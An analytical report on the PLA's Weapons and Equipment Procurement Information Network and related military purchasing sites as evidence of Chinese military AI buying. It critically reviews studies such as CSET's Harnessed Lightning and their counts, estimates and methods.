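# The PLA's Weapons and Equipment Procurement Information Network as a source on Chinese military AI buying

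## What is the Network, and what does it publish?

The Weapons and Equipment Procurement Information Network (全军武器装备采购信息网, weain.mil.cn), or the Network, is a website of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, that carries announcements of equipment needs, tenders and contract awards. The PLA answers to the Central Military Commission, a Communist Party body under Xi Jinping. The site opened in January 2015. Such notices have become the main public evidence of what artificial intelligence (AI) the PLA buys and who sells it. A dated notice in which a unit asks for image-recognition software is stronger evidence of its plans than a general's speech about future war.

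### Why a secretive military advertises

For most of its history the PLA bought its weapons from a closed circle of state arms groups, and these still dominate. *Open Arms* (Angliviel de la Beaumelle, Spevack and Thorne, 2019), a study for the Washington research group C4ADS, counts 11 of them, including the electronics group CETC, the space and missile group CASC and the land-weapons group NORINCO. China set up a General Armament Department in 1998 as the military's procurement arm (Lewis, 2005, *PLA Procurement Website*). The services also have their own armament departments, and individual units issue tenders. Private companies had no good way to learn what the PLA wanted. "Procurement information used to be confidential," said Qin Zhen, an editor at a Beijing weapons magazine, in a remark that International Business Times repeated in *China launches weapons procurement website*.

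Military-civil fusion is China's policy of drawing civilian firms and universities into military work. Xi made it a national strategy in 2015 and later became chair of a central commission for it. Although the PLA prefers secrecy, it has to publish at least some of what it wants, because civilian firms cannot bid for work they have never heard of. Angliviel de la Beaumelle and colleagues base their whole study on this need to publish.

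The PLA calls building AI and autonomy into its forces "intelligentization" (智能化). Its planners treat this as the stage after mechanization (engines and armour) and informatization (networks and sensors). Much of the talent for it works in commercial companies and civilian universities, so AI increases the PLA's need for civilian suppliers.

The site was also meant to curb corruption. It opened during an anti-graft campaign whose targets included Xu Caihou, a former vice chairman of the Central Military Commission. International Business Times' *China launches military procurement website to make defence operations more transparent* set the launch in that context. Qin also expected open notices to reduce personal influence. The results against corruption look poor. In July 2023 the equipment department issued a notice about investigations into people who leaked project information and helped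 certain companies win bids, according to South China Morning Post's *China's military disqualifies procurement company for 'serious risks' of leaked secrets*. Li Shangfu, who had run the department from 2017 to 2022, lost his post as defence minister that October without explanation.

### From 350 items to 2,000 projects

The General Armament Department opened the site on 4 January 2015. It had already released around 200 procurement items to more than 100 private enterprises at a forum in May 2014, as Xinhua reported in *China launches website on military weaponry procurement* (2015). The department said the site was meant to speed up procurement reform, break down barriers and improve competition. The site would publish new equipment needs twice a year, on the first working days of January and July.

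The site listed about 350 items at launch, including wheeled 4G base stations and composite materials. Qin pointed out that it listed parts but not major platforms such as fighter jets and main tanks. Qin thought private firms lacked the experience to build those platforms but might outdo the arms groups on smaller products such as computer chips. The focus on components matters for AI, which the PLA often buys as software or as a subsystem.

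In a reorganization of the high command that began in late 2015, an Equipment Development Department directly under the Central Military Commission replaced the General Armament Department and took over the Network. In August 2016, the new department and the armament departments of the Army and Navy published research projects on the site for the first time, listing over 800 projects with 3.7 billion yuan in funding. Xinhua's *China releases weaponry research project information* (2016) also reports that the site by then had over 9,000 enterprises and institutions as users and had issued more than 2,000 pieces of procurement information.

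The department's next release, in April 2017, was larger, with more than 2,000 projects worth an estimated 6 billion yuan (US$870 million), as Zhou reported in *China opens military contracts worth billions of yuan to private companies*. The average was no more than 3 million yuan a project, and the total was well under 1 per cent of a single year's military budget. These were research contracts of a size that a small technology company could take on.

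New regulations on equipment procurement took effect in November 2021. Janes, the defence publisher, found that very few details of their content had emerged.

### One purchase, notice by notice

In the summer of 2018, a PLA unit posted a notice seeking ship-targeting technology based on deep learning, the method behind most modern image recognition. A later notice listed the tender as fulfilled. Angliviel de la Beaumelle and colleagues found both notices on a PLA procurement platform that they do not name. A purchase can produce more than two notices.

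A purchase may begin with a requirement notice, in which the buyer describes what it needs so that suppliers can decide whether to prepare an offer. These notices can be very detailed. In September 2025, the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), a PLA university, posted a requirement for information-security equipment on its own website (NUDT, *信息安全设备采购项目需求公示材料*, 2025). It lists ten items with quantities, including six network sensors and five rehearsals of an emergency response. The university insists on Chinese brands and asks for compatibility with Chinese operating systems and processors. Outsiders can learn from such a list what the buyer's networks lack and how far the buyer has moved away from foreign technology.

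For standard goods, the buyer may issue an inquiry (询价), which asks for price quotes against a fixed specification. For anything more complicated, it issues a bid solicitation, also known as a request for proposals (RFP), which states what to supply, who may bid, and sometimes the most the buyer will pay. In 上海长征医院's *某软件系统软件测评和安全测评服务采购通知书* (2025), Shanghai Changzheng Hospital, a naval teaching hospital, called for bids to test a piece of software. The hospital set a ceiling of 180,000 yuan, required a Chinese-registered bidder whose legal representative holds Chinese nationality, and ruled out joint bids and subcontracting. It did not name the software, which the title calls only 某 ("a certain") software system. A keyword search for AI would miss a notice like this even if the software used AI.

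When a supplier wins a tender, the buyer publishes an award notice, normally with the supplier's name and often with the price. If the buyer believes that only one company can do the job, it skips competitive bidding and publishes a sole-source announcement that names the company and usually gives a reason. The buyer usually publishes this announcement before signing the contract so that rivals can object. Buyers also publish modification notices, which change a deadline or a specification, and annulment notices, which cancel a tender, for instance because too few qualified suppliers came forward.

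Requirements, inquiries and solicitations are evidence of demand because they show what a unit wanted on a certain date, while awards and sole-source announcements are evidence of supply. Neither group of notices proves that the product arrived or worked. Anyone who counts notices also has to account for modifications and annulments, since a tender that the buyer annuls and reissues will otherwise count as two purchases.

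### Grades, and who may read them

Notices come in three grades: public (公开), confidential (秘密) and secret (机密). Only the public ones include details. Confidential and secret are the lower and middle levels of China's three-level system of state secrets; the highest, 绝密, does not appear in the published counts. English translations of the grades differ. *Open Arms* translates 秘密 as "secret" and 机密 as "classified", so "secret" in that study means the milder of the two restricted grades. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, later counted notices by the same three grades in its report *Harnessed Lightning* (2021).

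The Network handled classified work early on. Its April 2017 release included 531 requirements that involved classified information, and an unnamed officer suggested that including them could help set clearer standards for bids.

Private enterprises, military purchasing departments, the arms groups and individuals could all register when the site opened. It divided its readers into visitors, registered users and certified users, each with different access, according to ECNS's *PLA launches website for military equipment procurement* (2015), which did not give the conditions for certification. By August 2016, over 800 enterprises had gone to offline consultation points in Beijing, Shanghai, Shenyang, Shenzhen, Chongqing and Xi'an for more information than the website showed. A qualified company probably saw only a bare entry for a graded notice online, then read the rest at one of these offices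 after showing its papers.

A company needs up to four military production licences, depending on the product, and one certifies that it can handle classified work. Angliviel de la Beaumelle and colleagues report that direct foreign ownership disqualifies a company, as does indirect foreign ownership above 20 per cent. Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan count as foreign under the rule, and a Chinese owner's foreign spouse can also count against the company. The authorities loosened the system in other respects between 2015 and 2018, when they cut the list of products that need a licence by 62 per cent, to 285.

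### The other purchasing sites

The Military Procurement Network (军队采购网, plap.mil.cn) is a separate and apparently older PLA website that is easy to confuse with the Network. Lewis noted the launch of a PLA purchasing site at plap.cn in October 2005. The notes to *Open Arms* list that address under the military's logistics department, whereas the Network belongs to the equipment side.

The difference shows in the purchases that the Military Procurement Network (军队采购网) handles. Its August 2026 call for reports of purchasing violations in the Rocket Force, *官方：征集火箭军部队违规采购问题* (2026), covered goods and services, construction, food and medicines. In November it suspended a courier company, a tea seller, a state construction group and an airport operator from PLA-wide purchasing for violations in military procurement projects, without disclosing what the violations were or how long the suspensions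 would last. 每日经济新闻's *八马茶业、紫光软件系统、中国交通建设集团、三亚凤凰国际机场等被暂停全军采购资格* (2026) lists a software company, 紫光软件系统, among those suspended, so information technology is not confined to one of the two sites. NUDT also runs tenders through the Military Procurement Network. Its instructions to bidders, *电子投标注意事项*, bar Teslas from campus and require a digital certificate, an electronic bid and attendance on campus for the opening.

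The best evidence that the Network and the Military Procurement Network are separate channels, both in use, comes from a supplier's suspension. *高凌信息：被军采网列入军队采购暂停处理名单* (第一财经, 2026) reports that the listed company 高凌信息 announced on 27 October 2026 that the Military Procurement Network had suspended it. The company said that the two sites were its only direct routes into military purchasing, and that the suspension affected only the Military Procurement Network, which had brought in less than 5 per cent of the company's revenue over three years.

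The arms groups also buy, and they run their own tender sites. NORINCO's site covers drafting tenders, bidding, evaluation, award and complaints, under rules set out in 中国兵工物资集团's *中国兵器电子招标投标交易平台交易规则*. A notice there shows what an arms group wants from its subcontractors, and the PLA may be one or two steps away from the purchase. Provinces and private operators run other platforms, and the PLA's own newspaper has warned readers of fraud on some of them.

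### Early readers abroad

*China Launches Weapons Acquisition Website* (2015) reports that the link failed when an American outlet tried it in the Network's first days, and that only a cached copy opened. That may have been an early technical problem, but access from abroad has narrowed since.

By 2018 journalists were using the Network as a source. The Washington Times (2018) found a notice there in which the Equipment Development Department sought an "Open Source Intelligence Database on Foreign Militaries", to be built in six months. The database was to cover the armed forces of the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Japan and India, among others, with data on senior officers, military researchers, conferences, airfields, piers, radars and missile bases. The newspaper presented this as spying with the help of AI, but the passages it quoted from the notice describe collecting and processing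 data and do not mention AI. It based the link to AI on what unnamed American officials believed about Chinese data collection in general. The notice is good evidence that the department wanted the database, but the story does not show whether anyone built it.

*Open Arms* moved from single notices to bulk data, examining 8,430 announcements from between 6 June 2018 and 26 March 2019. It describes its source only as a national-level, PLA-run platform for military equipment. That description would fit the Network, but the only national platform whose address appears in the paper's notes is plap.cn, so it would be wrong to attribute the figures to either site.

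More than 60 per cent of the announcements were public, 30 per cent were 秘密 and 7 per cent 机密. The Network published 6,522 invitations to bid but only 1,908 awards. The study could not determine whether the other 71 per cent of invitations had failed, had gone to suppliers without an announcement, or had moved to other channels. Timing must explain some of the gap, since a tender from March 2019 had no time to reach an award. November and December 2018 accounted for 40 per cent of all announcements, with a peak on the day after the publication of an official assessment of military-civil fusion. The study suggests that buyers may have been responding to party signals, but a rush to spend the year's budget would look much the same, and ten months of data are too few to tell the two apart.

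The public areas of the platform rarely identified buyers, but 693 titles contained the five-digit numbers that PLA units use in place of their names, with 113 different numbers appearing. Unit 61886, allegedly a leading offensive cyber unit, sought to buy air conditioning, LEDs and Huawei servers.

The platform also had a catalogue in which companies advertised their products. A listing shows only that a company offered a product, so it is weaker evidence than Angliviel de la Beaumelle and colleagues suggest when they treat participation as a clear sign that a company supplies the armed forces. They found 66 drone products from 36 suppliers and 120 "intelligent" (智能) products from 93 suppliers. The count of "intelligent" products doesn't measure military AI, since the two examples they give are a maritime monitoring platform and a rack for storing guns.

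## How did "Harnessed Lightning" turn notices into findings?

Two years after *Open Arms*, Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy (2021) at CSET tried to count the AI that the PLA had ordered. For *Harnessed Lightning*, they reviewed eight months of procurement notices from 2020 and identified 343 contract awards that they judged to involve AI or autonomy. It is the founding study of its kind, and its figures are widely cited, but they describe 2020 and don't show how much AI the PLA buys today.

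### A source without a name

Fedasiuk and colleagues describe their material as purchasing information "published directly by the Chinese military", but do not name the website or say whether there was more than one. CSET also put the 343 award notices online after removing telephone numbers, e-mail addresses, links to potentially malicious websites and any text that would "expose the source" of the data, according to the notes to its *Raw Data Used in the Production of Harnessed Lightning*. In *We Spent a Year Investigating What the Chinese Army Is Buying*, a magazine article about the study, Fedasiuk calls the records "publicly available" but again names no site.

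The Network is the obvious candidate for the source of CSET's notices. It is the PLA-wide site for equipment, and the notices run from requirements to awards and carry the three grades one would expect to find there. But this is only an inference, and the records also include toilet seats, toilet paper and staplers, which sound more like the general supplies that the Military Procurement Network handles. CSET may have drawn on several sites, or the arms groups may post everything they buy in one place.

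CSET gives no reason for hiding the source. It may have wanted to protect its access. CSET notes that The Wall Street Journal later mentioned it among the think tanks whose reports had helped prompt Beijing to restrict foreign use of Chinese databases. Outsiders can read the 343 notices and dispute whether a given purchase was really AI, but because the source is hidden, they cannot search the other 65,864 for AI purchases that CSET missed.

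### Filtering 66,207 notices

The dataset covers 30 March to 1 December 2020 and contains 66,207 notices of all types. Fedasiuk and colleagues worked mainly with the 21,086 award notices, of which 17,239 came from competitive bidding and 3,847 from a single source. Excluding the confidential and secret awards left 18,354 public ones.

Even an award notice does not always confirm a purchase. According to CSET's notes on the data, a competitive award usually lists two or three companies, with the winner marked "number one" (第一), and the deadline in a notice may be the last day for protests. Rivals could therefore still challenge the ranking in some of these notices.

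"Harnessed Lightning" also uses "PLA contract" broadly. The PLA's service branches awarded only 3,726 of the 18,354 contracts. Arms groups, theatre commands, military academies and research institutes awarded the other 14,628. CSET includes the arms groups because the official records treat them as extensions of the PLA. In the final sample, the largest single buyer of AI was CASC, the space and missile group, with 82 contracts. When a CASC institute orders a sensor, the PLA may be paying for it indirectly, but CASC may also want it for a civilian satellite.

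To find AI contracts, the researchers searched contract names for 14 keywords. These ranged from narrow terms, such as "artificial intelligence" (人工智能) and "computer vision" (计算机视觉), to very broad ones, such as "automatic" (自动), "unmanned" (无人), "prediction" (预测) and "learning" (学习). The team had started with explicit phrases, then widened the list to miss fewer relevant contracts. The search matched 523 contracts, many of which had nothing to do with AI. "Learning", for example, matched contracts for military education as well as machine learning.

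The researchers then read the names and descriptions and threw out 180 contracts, which left 343, or 1.9 per cent of the public awards. They rejected moulds and wing parts for drones, "intelligent welding systems", "automatic drilling equipment", semi-automated blasting gear and a study of prediction methods for low-emission gas turbines. They kept off-the-shelf drones, intelligent weather monitoring, intelligent power distribution and a research project on algorithms that use seismic waves to work out how deep a projectile has penetrated.

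This definition of AI is broad, as Fedasiuk and colleagues acknowledge. The cheapest contract they kept was for a 9,000-yuan ($1,300) "intelligent" sound-and-light alarm. They also found it hard to tell remotely piloted aircraft from autonomous ones. The 1.9 per cent therefore covers AI, autonomy and some ordinary automation, and a stricter definition would give a lower figure.

The search also missed contracts because it checked only their names. It would have excluded those with vague titles, like Shanghai Changzheng Hospital's, and it probably excluded a good deal of computer hardware, since a name that gives only a chip's model number contains none of the 14 keywords. CSET's follow-up study, *Silicon Twist*, returned to the 2020 records and found 24 public contracts for 97 AI chips, nearly all American-designed. The published data do not show which error is larger.

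### A check by machine

The team checked its labels with Elicit, a research assistant that the lab Ought had built on OpenAI's GPT-3 language model. According to the appendix, Elicit was used to sort the contracts by application, such as vehicles or logistics, though the main text mentions it alongside the keyword search, as if it had helped to decide what counted as AI. Elicit took the authors' labels for some contracts as examples and then labelled the others. Its labels matched the authors' in 50 per cent of cases. One author reviewed the mismatches, changed some of the labels and ran Elicit again, which raised the match to 62 per cent. The authors kept their own labels where the two still differed.

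This is a weak check. A program that answered "vehicles" every time would have matched about 35 per cent of the final labels. Agreement rose to 62 per cent after an author changed labels while looking at the disagreements, so the rise is not independent confirmation. Having a second person label the contracts without seeing the first set of labels would have been a better test. The counts by application are therefore rough, and the total of 343 depends on the authors' judgement alone.

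"Harnessed Lightning" gives inconsistent figures for some of its totals. The number of public notices of all types is 49,493 in the text, 49,913 in a table and 45,868 in the appendix. Only 49,913, added to the 14,024 confidential and 2,270 secret notices, gives the overall total of 66,207. The same table lists 18,573 public awards, 219 more than the 18,354 in the rest of the report. This difference in awards hardly affects the main result, since 343 is 1.87 per cent of the lower figure and 1.85 per cent of the higher.

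### What the PLA ordered, and from whom

More than a third of the AI awards, 121, were for intelligent or autonomous vehicles, mostly aircraft. Another 63 were for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, 38 for maintenance and logistics, and 29 for information and electronic warfare. Simulation and training accounted for 22, command and control for 15, and automated target recognition for 14. The rest fit none of these categories.

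Some contract names show what the PLA was buying. In July 2020 the Naval Aviation University ordered a system from Harbin Engineering University to detect targets at sea using deep learning. The Ground Force hired 4Paradigm, a large AI company, to provide decision-support software for battalion and company commanders. A unit of the Strategic Support Force, the branch then responsible for space, cyber and information warfare, bought a "multilingual intelligent text processing system".

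Other names are ambiguous. In October 2020 the Ground Force placed a $900,000 order for "drone swarm targets". The appendix, apparently referring to the same order, describes it as the development of a drone swarm, but the name could just as well mean targets for air-defence crews to practise against.

The low counts for command and control and for target recognition are hard to interpret. Fedasiuk and colleagues think the most significant command projects are classified. They fill the gap with advertisements from companies that claim the PLA as a client or partner, but admit that they could not confirm the purchases. In his magazine article, Fedasiuk uses the same low counts to suggest that China does not appear focused on lethal autonomous weapons. If the important projects are secret, the public counts cannot support that inference. "Harnessed Lightning" wrongly states in its conclusion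 that a plurality of the contracts concern information operations and control of the electromagnetic spectrum. By its own count, these were 8 per cent, far behind vehicles.

AI made up a much larger share of the service branches' awards than of everyone else's. The figures below come from Fedasiuk and colleagues, except for the last row, which was calculated by subtraction.

| Buyer | AI share of public awards | AI-related awards | All public awards |
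|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Strategic Support Force | 3.9% | 65 | 1,674 |
| Ground Force | 8.5% | 58 | 682 |
| Navy | 4.6% | 51 | 1,102 |
| Air Force | 5.0% | 10 | 199 |
| Rocket Force | 5.8% | 4 | 69 |
| All five branches | 5.0% | 188 | 3,726 |
| All other buyers | 1.1% | 155 | 14,628 |

These numbers are a poor basis for ranking the branches. The Air Force surely bought more equipment than its 199 listed awards cover, so the differences between the branches' totals presumably reflect how much each branch publishes as well as what it wants.

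The researchers found 273 suppliers named across 331 of the awards. Most suppliers won a single contract, and none won more than four. The researchers checked each supplier's website, job advertisements and ownership records, and classed 166 (61 per cent) as private companies. About a quarter were subsidiaries of state-owned enterprises, and 9 per cent were universities. Most of the private companies had fewer than 50 employees.

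CSET's summary of the report describes most of the suppliers as private technology companies founded after 2010, but only 108 of the 273 (40 per cent) were both private and founded since 2010. Counting companies also gives a firm with one tiny order the same weight as a large contractor. CSET's later study of awards from 2023 and 2024 found that state groups and research institutes were the leading suppliers.

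American policymakers paid most attention to the finding on export controls. Only 22 of the 273 suppliers, or 8 per cent, faced specific restrictions under lists kept by the US Departments of Commerce, the Treasury and Defense. The South China Morning Post reversed this, reporting that only 22 were *not* subject to Commerce Department restrictions. The United States also restricts sales to known military users in China, so unlisted suppliers can still face limits. But an exporter has to know that the customer is a military supplier, and it is easy to miss a small company that appears on no list.

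### The $1.6 billion estimate

The study's best-known number is its estimate that the PLA spends more than $1.6 billion a year on AI-related systems and equipment. Fedasiuk and colleagues could not add this up from the notices, so they worked down from the defence budget. China's official budget for 2021 was $209 billion. Equipment took about 41 per cent of the budget in 2017, the last year with a published breakdown. If that share had not changed, equipment spending was about $86 billion, and the rest is one multiplication:

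$86 billion × 1.9% ≈ $1.6 billion

The endnote's estimate has a serious flaw because it applies AI's 1.9 per cent share of the number of contracts to the equipment budget. This works only if AI contracts cost as much, on average, as everything else in that budget. If two of a hundred purchases are AI software and another is a destroyer, AI's share of the spending will be below 2 per cent. A minor problem is that the endnote presents the result as spending in 2020, although the budget is for 2021.

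The prices in the sample imply much lower spending than the published estimate of $1.6 billion a year. Of the 343 AI awards, 205 have a stated price. Together they come to $49 million, an average of about $240,000. If the other 138 cost the same on average, the whole sample is worth about $82 million over eight months, or $123 million a year. The published estimate is 13 times as large. At the sample's rate of about 515 AI awards a year, the average award would have to cost $3.1 million to reach $1.6 billion, which is more than the most expensive AI contract with a stated price, a $3 million data platform for drones.

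Fedasiuk and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They call $1.6 billion a "floor" because the contracts are small, the PLA's largest programmes are probably classified or otherwise missing, and much of the money for a new technology goes into research rather than finished products.

The missing programmes are a good reason to think that real spending exceeds $123 million a year, perhaps by a lot, but not that it exceeds $1.6 billion. The $86 billion is an estimate of the whole official equipment budget, so the $1.6 billion already includes 1.9 per cent of any secret purchases within that budget, and adding them again would count them twice. Their real AI share could be above 1.9 per cent, or well below it if most of the money goes on hulls, engines and missiles. The result also depends heavily on the share used, and would be $4.3 billion with the service branches' 5.0 per cent.

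The calculation therefore does not justify calling $1.6 billion a "floor", though the true figure may well exceed it. The minimum that the notices support is the $49 million in stated prices, and even that depends on the broad definition of AI. McFaul and Bresnick are more cautious in CSET's more recent *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (2026), where they acknowledge that public procurement documents do not allow comprehensive claims about the PLA's adoption of AI.

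Endnote 41 also contains an error. It gives the value of the 205 priced contracts as 3.5 billion yuan, or $49 million, but at about seven yuan to the dollar, the yuan figure should be about 350 million. The error does not affect the $1.6 billion figure, which is not based on the contract prices.

Fedasiuk and colleagues also compare China with the United States, using a range of $1.6 billion to $2.7 billion for the PLA. The lower figure is a guess about purchases, while the upper one comes from an earlier CSET estimate of the most that China could have spent on defence-related AI research in 2018, "and possibly much less". They judge the PLA's spending to be about equal to that of the American military, citing $800 million to $1.3 billion on AI in 2020 and a further $1.7 billion to $3.5 billion on unmanned and autonomous systems. Their Chinese sample includes autonomous systems, so the fair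 comparison is with the American total of $2.5 billion to $4.8 billion. An endnote mentions the difference in definitions, but the executive summary describes the two countries' spending as roughly equivalent.

The claim of parity spread quickly. The Record's *China's PLA has made 'extraordinary progress' in procuring AI for combat* repeated it along with the range, but warned that many purchases are probably classified. It also said that PLA units generally leave the buying to state-owned enterprises, although the service branches had awarded 55 per cent of the AI contracts. A U.S. Naval Institute article that CSET quotes on its website says the study "found" the $1.6 billion figure. The quoted sentence omits the report's condition that the estimate holds only if public contracts reflect the PLA's priorities.

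## What have later studies of the notices found?

Since 2021 researchers have mostly studied who wins the PLA's AI contracts, what units request, and which chips and models they name, rather than total AI spending. Two CSET studies cover the same two years. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) examines award notices, and *China’s Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines requests for proposals. In *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (2026), Costello looked for American chips. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (October 2025) covers contracts that mention DeepSeek, a Chinese AI lab. Datenna's *Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* (2025) uses the company's own commercial database. None of the source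 descriptions below identifies the Network.

| Study | Source as described | Period | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| McFaul and colleagues | Award notices published by the PLA | 2023–2024 | 2,857 AI-related awards |
| Probasco and colleagues | RFPs published by the PLA | 2023–2024 | Over 9,000 AI-related RFPs |
| Costello | Official military procurement channels | 2019–2025 | Over 3,800 records on computing |
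| Jamestown Foundation | A procurement platform run by the PLA | Six months of 2025 | Dozens of notices naming DeepSeek |
| Datenna | PLA procurement records | Since 2020 | 1,617 tenders out of over 850,000 records |

### Sorting with a language model

Like the 2021 team, McFaul and colleagues began with keywords, but their list has hundreds of terms. They then checked the project title of each matching notice against further lists of AI and non-AI words, and separately used OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini to classify the notice against a written definition. They accepted the result if the two checks agreed. Otherwise, a person read the notice and decided. Probasco and colleagues used the same method on the RFPs.

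However, nobody reviews mistakes that both tests make, and there are probably some. The title words that mark a project as AI include "data" (数据), "server" (服务器) and "experiment" (实验), and the definition covers data processing and any hardware that may support AI. Both tests could therefore count an ordinary database server as AI.

The new sample therefore can't be used to measure growth since 2020. CSET found AI awards at a rate of about 515 a year then and about 1,430 a year in 2023 and 2024, but it counted different things each time. The choice of search terms greatly affects the results. Datenna searched for only two words, 智能 and 智慧, which both mean roughly "smart" or "intelligent", and flagged fewer tenders in more than five years than CSET found awards in two.

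### Many small winners and a few large ones

Of the 2,857 award notices, 2,090 give a price. These prices total $535.5 million and average about $256,000, close to the average in the 2020 sample. McFaul and colleagues counted 3,789 bidders, 1,560 of which won at least one contract, and classified the 338 that won at least two. They call a company a "nontraditional vendor" if it reports no state ownership. In the table, the number of state-owned enterprises was calculated by subtraction, and their contract total was calculated from the study's averages.

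| Type of supplier | Suppliers | Contracts | Stated value | Average priced contract |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | 764 | $100.8m | $170,048 |
| Research institutions | 55 | 423 | $43.4m | $161,438 |
| State-owned enterprises | 40 | about 410 | $242.9m | $747,340 |

Nontraditional vendors won the most contracts as a group because there are so many of them, but they averaged only about three each. State-owned enterprises averaged about ten each and took 63 per cent of the stated value. The Chinese Academy of Sciences won the most contracts, with 92, followed by CETC with 90. Eleven of the top 15 vendors were state-owned enterprises or research institutions with defence ties. The speech-technology company iFlytek Digital was the only nontraditional vendor to win at least 20 contracts.

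The ranking depends partly on whether subsidiaries count as separate suppliers. McFaul and colleagues credited a subsidiary's contracts to its parent, which reduced 439 repeat winners to 338. CETC has dozens of semi-autonomous institutes and hundreds of commercial subsidiaries. Its 54th Institute won seven contracts, well behind iFlytek Digital. Merging subsidiaries with their parents makes sense for identifying which groups the PLA depends on, but it makes the market look more concentrated than it would to a company bidding against a single CETC institute.

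Contract values are firmer evidence of state dominance. Institutes and laboratories inside the state-owned enterprises won only 121 contracts, but these were worth $132.9 million, more than all the nontraditional vendors' contracts combined. One CETC institute in Nanjing won $5.1 million for a single big-data system.

The 2021 study found that most suppliers were private companies, many of them young, and the mix of suppliers has changed little since. In the 2025 study's sample, 72 per cent of suppliers are nontraditional vendors and two-thirds of those were founded after 2010, so about 48 per cent of all suppliers are young nontraditional vendors. The comparable figure in 2021 was 40 per cent, but the samples aren't equivalent because the 2021 study included companies with a single contract and its researchers looked up ownership records. The 2025 study also looked at contract value and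 found that most of the money went to older state groups.

Vendors classed as "nontraditional" can also have state backing. Sichuan Tengden, a drone maker founded in 2016 by a former state aircraft designer, counts as one although two provincial-level governments have invested heavily in it. It sold the Rocket Force its TB-001 combat drone, which has flown reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan. McFaul and colleagues call this one of the first known cases of a company outside the state sector supplying the PLA with a complete weapon system. The sale is a success for military-civil fusion, but Tengden's ties to the state make it a poor example of an outside start-up entering the defense market.

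McFaul and colleagues also argue that state-owned enterprises face real competition, because nontraditional vendors and research institutions each won 61 per cent of the contracts they bid for, close to the 63 per cent for state-owned enterprises. They warn that notices list only the three best bids. A bigger problem is that the calculation covers only organizations that won at least twice. More than 2,200 bidders never won anything, and if most of them were small private companies, the true success rate for such companies would be far lower.

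Foreign researchers who vet a Chinese university by its general reputation could easily miss its work for the military. Of the 51 universities in the sample that won at least two contracts, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank that tracks Chinese universities' military links, had rated 29 as high or very high risk. The other 22 had medium or low ratings or were missing from its tracker. East China Normal University, rated low, won five contracts, including one for software that helps unmanned vehicles interpret their surroundings.

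CSET also found an increase over time, from 1,039 AI-related PLA award notices between May and December 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024. That is a rise of 20 per cent, although the study gives 16. The comparison starts in May because some notices from early 2023 are missing. The notices' stated value rose by 12.5 per cent. McFaul and colleagues conclude that the PLA significantly expanded its AI procurement. That may be right, but they don't say how many notices of all kinds the PLA published in each period, and it may have published more of every kind.

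### What units ask for

RFPs contain far more technical detail than award notices. Probasco and colleagues used a language model to translate their RFPs, read a large subset and checked the Chinese originals. They concentrated on command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence and targeting, and left most requests for robots, vehicles and chips to later reports. They did not count requests by purpose, because some RFPs are too vague to classify and others cover several tasks.

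Many of the requests are for decision-support systems, software that gathers information and helps a commander choose what to do. One RFP is for a system that would sort certain events by time, place and circumstances and predict how they will develop. Others are for software that crawls the deep web and combines news reports with maps and commercial data. An officer might use such a system to follow unrest abroad or a diplomatic crisis. At the tactical level, one unit wanted to control more than 80 airborne assets at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

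Another request describes an "intelligent deepfake system". The supplier would collect video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages and build a searchable library of samples. An operator could then swap a face or head in a video for one from the library, or generate a new scene with a voice track. A separate RFP covers deepfake detection, including four models and three datasets for testing them. Another is for portable deepfake equipment for use in Tibet, so not all of the technology is meant for foreign audiences.

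The undersea requests may matter more in a war over Taiwan, though they look less dramatic. Units asked for software to recognize vessels by their sound, improve torpedo homing and build 3D images of small underwater objects. They also wanted models of ocean noise, salinity and temperature, all of which affect sonar performance. Oceanographers and fishing fleets use the same data, but the researchers say they assumed a military purpose because the buyer was the PLA.

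Probasco and colleagues infer two weaknesses from these requests. The first is that the PLA doesn't trust its officers' judgement and wants machines to compensate. Other research on the PLA supports this, but the requests do little to confirm it. The United States, Israel and Ukraine have all built decision-support systems, so wanting one is not a sign of poor officers. The second is that the PLA has trouble finding American submarines. The requests are better evidence for this, since they cover so many parts of the problem, from ocean temperature to torpedoes. But Probasco and colleagues give no count of these requests, so readers can't check how much the PLA emphasizes the problem.

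Some of the space requests are ambiguous even in Chinese. The word 目标 can mean a military target or any object a sensor detects, and an "algorithm" for following a satellite may be ordinary orbital mechanics. The researchers chose to include such cases.

Most of the RFPs have small budgets, and many require delivery within three to six months. Probasco and colleagues read this as a sign of prototyping and rapid experimentation, but it would also fit purchases of off-the-shelf software. Many RFPs also require bidders to have operated for at least three years, which is odd if the buyer is looking for new ideas. The researchers found no requests for major weapons systems.

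### Nvidia chips in the records

Costello's study for WireScreen, a corporate-data company, covers a narrower subject over a longer period. Its accompanying summary, *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (WireScreen, 2026), reports that more than 540 of the 3,800 records name a specific model of AI chip. Nvidia's A100 appears in 177 and the A800, a version made to comply with American export rules, in 70, so these two account for nearly half of the records that name a model. The newer H100 appears in 58 and its export version, the H800, in 17.

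The United States banned exports of the A100 to China in October 2022 and closed the A800 loophole a year later. The records start in 2019, so the 177 mentions of the A100 may include some from before the ban, and the summary does not give the number that came after it. The total is therefore not a count of violations. At least one request did come after the ban. In January 2024, a unit of the Cyberspace Force sought servers with A100-class chips and required that they run hashcat, a program for cracking passwords.

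Costello found that the controls caused shortages and failed tenders, and that buyers adapted. Some ordered servers from an approved Chinese brand that contained Nvidia chips. The Joint Logistics Support Force bought computing time instead of hardware through a 20-million-yuan ($2.8 million) agreement with Paratera, so there was no shipment for customs officers to stop. One of the 374 suppliers in Costello's study switched from food trading to chip distribution in a day. Exovera's analysis of restricted Nvidia purchases also found service contracts that give Chinese buyers access to the hardware.

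Some requests for chips appear in contracts for unrelated work. The Wire China describes a late 2022 contract in which a signals-intelligence unit in Nanjing paid 2.56 million yuan for construction work on a facility. The deliverables included four Nvidia workstations.

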